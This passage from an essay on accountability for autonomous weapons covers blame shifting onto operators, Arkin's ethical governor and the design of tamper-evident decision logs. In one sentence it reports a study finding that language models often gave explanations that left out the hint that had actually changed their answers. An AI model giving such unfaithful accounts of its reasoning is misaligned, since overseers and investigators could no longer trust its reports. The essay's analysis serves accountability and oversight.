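Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), worries instead that the wrong person will be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its makers, even if that operator had little control.

A civilian case shows how this can happen. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. US accident investigators reported that 1.3 seconds before impact, the car's software had determined that it needed to brake hard. Uber had switched off emergency braking while the computer was driving, and hadn't designed the system to alert the safety driver. Prosecutors found no basis for a criminal case against Uber and charged the driver, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded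 guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had neglected her job and deserved some blame, but it fell far more heavily on her than on the people who had designed a system that wouldn't alert her.

The Patriot crew was not treated this way, so Elish's claim describes only a tendency. Armed forces may protect operators who followed orders, especially when blaming them would draw attention to the orders.

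In August 2025, a Florida jury instead divided responsibility for a death, assigning a third to Tesla and two thirds to the driver. The driver had been using Tesla's Autopilot in 2019 when the car went through a junction and killed a young woman. Her family's lawyers argued that Tesla let drivers use the system on roads it wasn't designed for. The damages against Tesla came to about $243 million, and Tesla contested the verdict. Civil courts can divide responsibility by percentage, which suits a failure with several causes better than a verdict of guilty or not guilty.

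### Are commanders and states enough?

Many military lawyers think existing law already covers these cases. A commander who launches a munition decides to use force, just as he does when he orders artillery fire, which can also land in the wrong place. If he launches a munition over snow knowing that nobody has tested it there, he can't blame its software.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when the commander did all this properly. In a 2015 paper for the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, Jeffrey Caton describes responsibility for human judgement over force as shared among hardware and software testing, safety precautions, operator training and legal review. This gives more people a duty to prevent errors, but after an accident each can blame the others. Officials on some Pentagon AI projects didn't know whether anyone would monitor the projects after deployment, which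 suggests that nobody has been assigned some of these duties.

Some philosophers would close the responsibility gap in advance by having a senior official agree to answer for whatever a weapon does. This agreement gives the official a strong reason to ask about missed warnings. But imprisoning the official for an error they couldn't have prevented is harder to justify, so the agreement is a better basis for resignation or compensation than for criminal punishment.

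State responsibility doesn't require finding an individual culprit, and a state can pay compensation and change its weapons. But victims usually can't bring a claim against a foreign state themselves, and their own government may be too weak to press one or reluctant to press it against an ally. Human Rights Watch argued in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) that autonomous weapons would undermine the right to a remedy because of such gaps in accountability. A simple improvement would be for states to promise compensation whenever an autonomous weapon hits civilians by mistake, whether or not anyone broke the law, although this wouldn't settle who deserves blame.

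### A weapon that refuses

Soldiers must refuse orders that are clearly unlawful. Starting in 2007, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed giving weapons a comparable ability. In his design, a run-time monitor called the ethical governor checks each planned attack against stored rules from the laws of war and blocks those that break them.

A second component, the responsibility adviser, shows the operator and commander before a mission what they are taking responsibility for and requires them to accept it explicitly. If the operator wants to override the governor when it blocks an attack, she must accept responsibility for that as well. A third component compares the harm the machine predicted with the harm it later observes. If the harm is repeatedly worse than predicted, the machine restricts its own use of weapons, a response Arkin models on guilt.

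The roboticist Noel Sharkey and other critics object that the governor can apply its rules only to what the sensors detect. Software that can't tell a surrendering soldier from a fighting one will approve an attack on either. The restriction modelled on guilt also requires the machine to survive and assess the damage, but a loitering munition is destroyed in its own attack.

The responsibility adviser could also build Elish's crumple zone into the weapon, because it requires the operator and commander, who are there at the time, to accept responsibility, but not the designer who left out a lens check. After fifty missions, they may accept out of habit. Arkin's idea is more useful if the screen shows what is unusual about this mission, for example that testers never flew the munition over snow. A signature would then show that the person knew that specific fact. Refusal makes most sense for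 facts that a weapon can check, such as an expired permission, and commanders would have to accept that it will sometimes refuse a lawful attack.

### A record that nobody can alter

To assign responsibility in any of the four situations, investigators need to know what the weapon detected, what it reported and when. In its 2016 study, the Defense Science Board said it wanted an unalterable, comprehensible record. It suggested that a second processor, running beside the one in control, could record the inputs and the sequence of decisions, like an aircraft's black box.

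For the tank munition, a useful log would contain at least the following.

| Entry | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Version of software and settings | Recognition software of January, alert threshold 25% | Whether testers approved what flew |
| Sensor data around each decision | Pictures from the last ten seconds | What the munition could have detected |
| Self-tests and faults | Camera fault at 13:12, two restarts | What it did detect |
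| Position, time and their uncertainty | Two kilometres inside the boundary, within 50 metres | Whether it could know it was in the area |
| Orders received | Permission until 14:00, no recall received | Whether its authority was current |
| Messages sent and confirmed | Camera warning sent at 13:20:05, no confirmation | Whether a report reached anyone |
| The operator's screen and actions | Eleven other alerts open, attack approved after four seconds | Whether she had a fair chance to respond |

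The last entry protects the operator. A log that shows only "warning sent, attack approved" makes her look reckless, even if eleven other warnings covered the screen.

Software can make tampering visible by calculating a short digital fingerprint of each entry and including it in the next one. If somebody changes the entry for 13:12, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the entry after it. A forger could hide this by recalculating every later fingerprint, but the latest one would then differ from a copy kept by somebody else.

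A munition also has to send the log before it explodes. Ten seconds of video at five pictures a second and 100 kilobytes a picture is 5 megabytes. Sending that over a 200-kilobit-per-second link takes 200 seconds, more than twice as long as a 90-second dive. A one-kilobyte summary takes 0.04 seconds. Designers therefore have to choose what to send first, and under jamming the munition may not get anything through.

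The Defense Science Board also suggests that a machine about to fall into enemy hands could erase key data and programs. Erasing them keeps its design secret, but may destroy the evidence of why it failed. Encrypting the log would keep it secret without erasing it, as long as the enemy can't recover the key from the wreck.

### When the log gives the wrong reason

A log can be complete and unaltered and still mislead. Suppose it reads "tank, 97 per cent: turret, barrel and tracks detected". The software that wrote this may be separate from the network that chose the label, and may just list features that tanks usually have. The network may have responded to the ground, as the one in the radar experiment did when it identified vehicles that Shaya had blanked out. The logged reason would be plausible but have little to do with why the weapon attacked. Language models can also give misleading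 reasons. The models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2025 often explained an answer without mentioning the hint that had changed it.

Matthias distinguishes programs built from explicit rules, which can record the rule they applied for a person to read, from neural networks, which have no such rules to record. In the volume that Williams and Scharre edited, Tom Keeley proposes auditing and tracing a system's internal algorithms so that people can test it and hold someone accountable. He heads a company built around his own decision-making technology, so he has an interest in the proposal. His approach could work well for the rule that blocks an attack when a quarter of the picture is missing, but less well for the network that finds the tank.

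Investigators can test a logged reason by replaying the decision. They load the same software version, feed it the recorded pictures and check that it gives the same result. If the logged reason was the target's turret, they then cover the turret in the pictures and run the software again. If it still identifies a tank with 97 per cent confidence, the turret probably didn't matter much, and they can cover the background next. This test requires the original pictures, so a log of written reasons alone is a poor substitute for a log of the inputs.

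The log also repeats the weapon's errors. At Dhahran, a recorder using the Patriot's converted time would have had the same timing error that moved the range gate. A munition using a false satellite signal would log its position as inside the search area even if it was outside. A recorder with its own clock, and ideally its own way of finding its position, would give investigators independent readings to compare with the weapon's.

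They must also be able to get the record. In the Florida case, according to the Washington Post, Tesla said it couldn't find key crash data, and an expert hired by the family's side recovered it from the car's computer. Families of people killed by a weapon will rarely have that chance. In 2003 the British inquiry could use the Tornado's data recorder and witness statements from both countries because the US Army co-operated with the Ministry of Defence. The Defense Science Board published only a short summary of its Patriot investigation, and the full report is classified.
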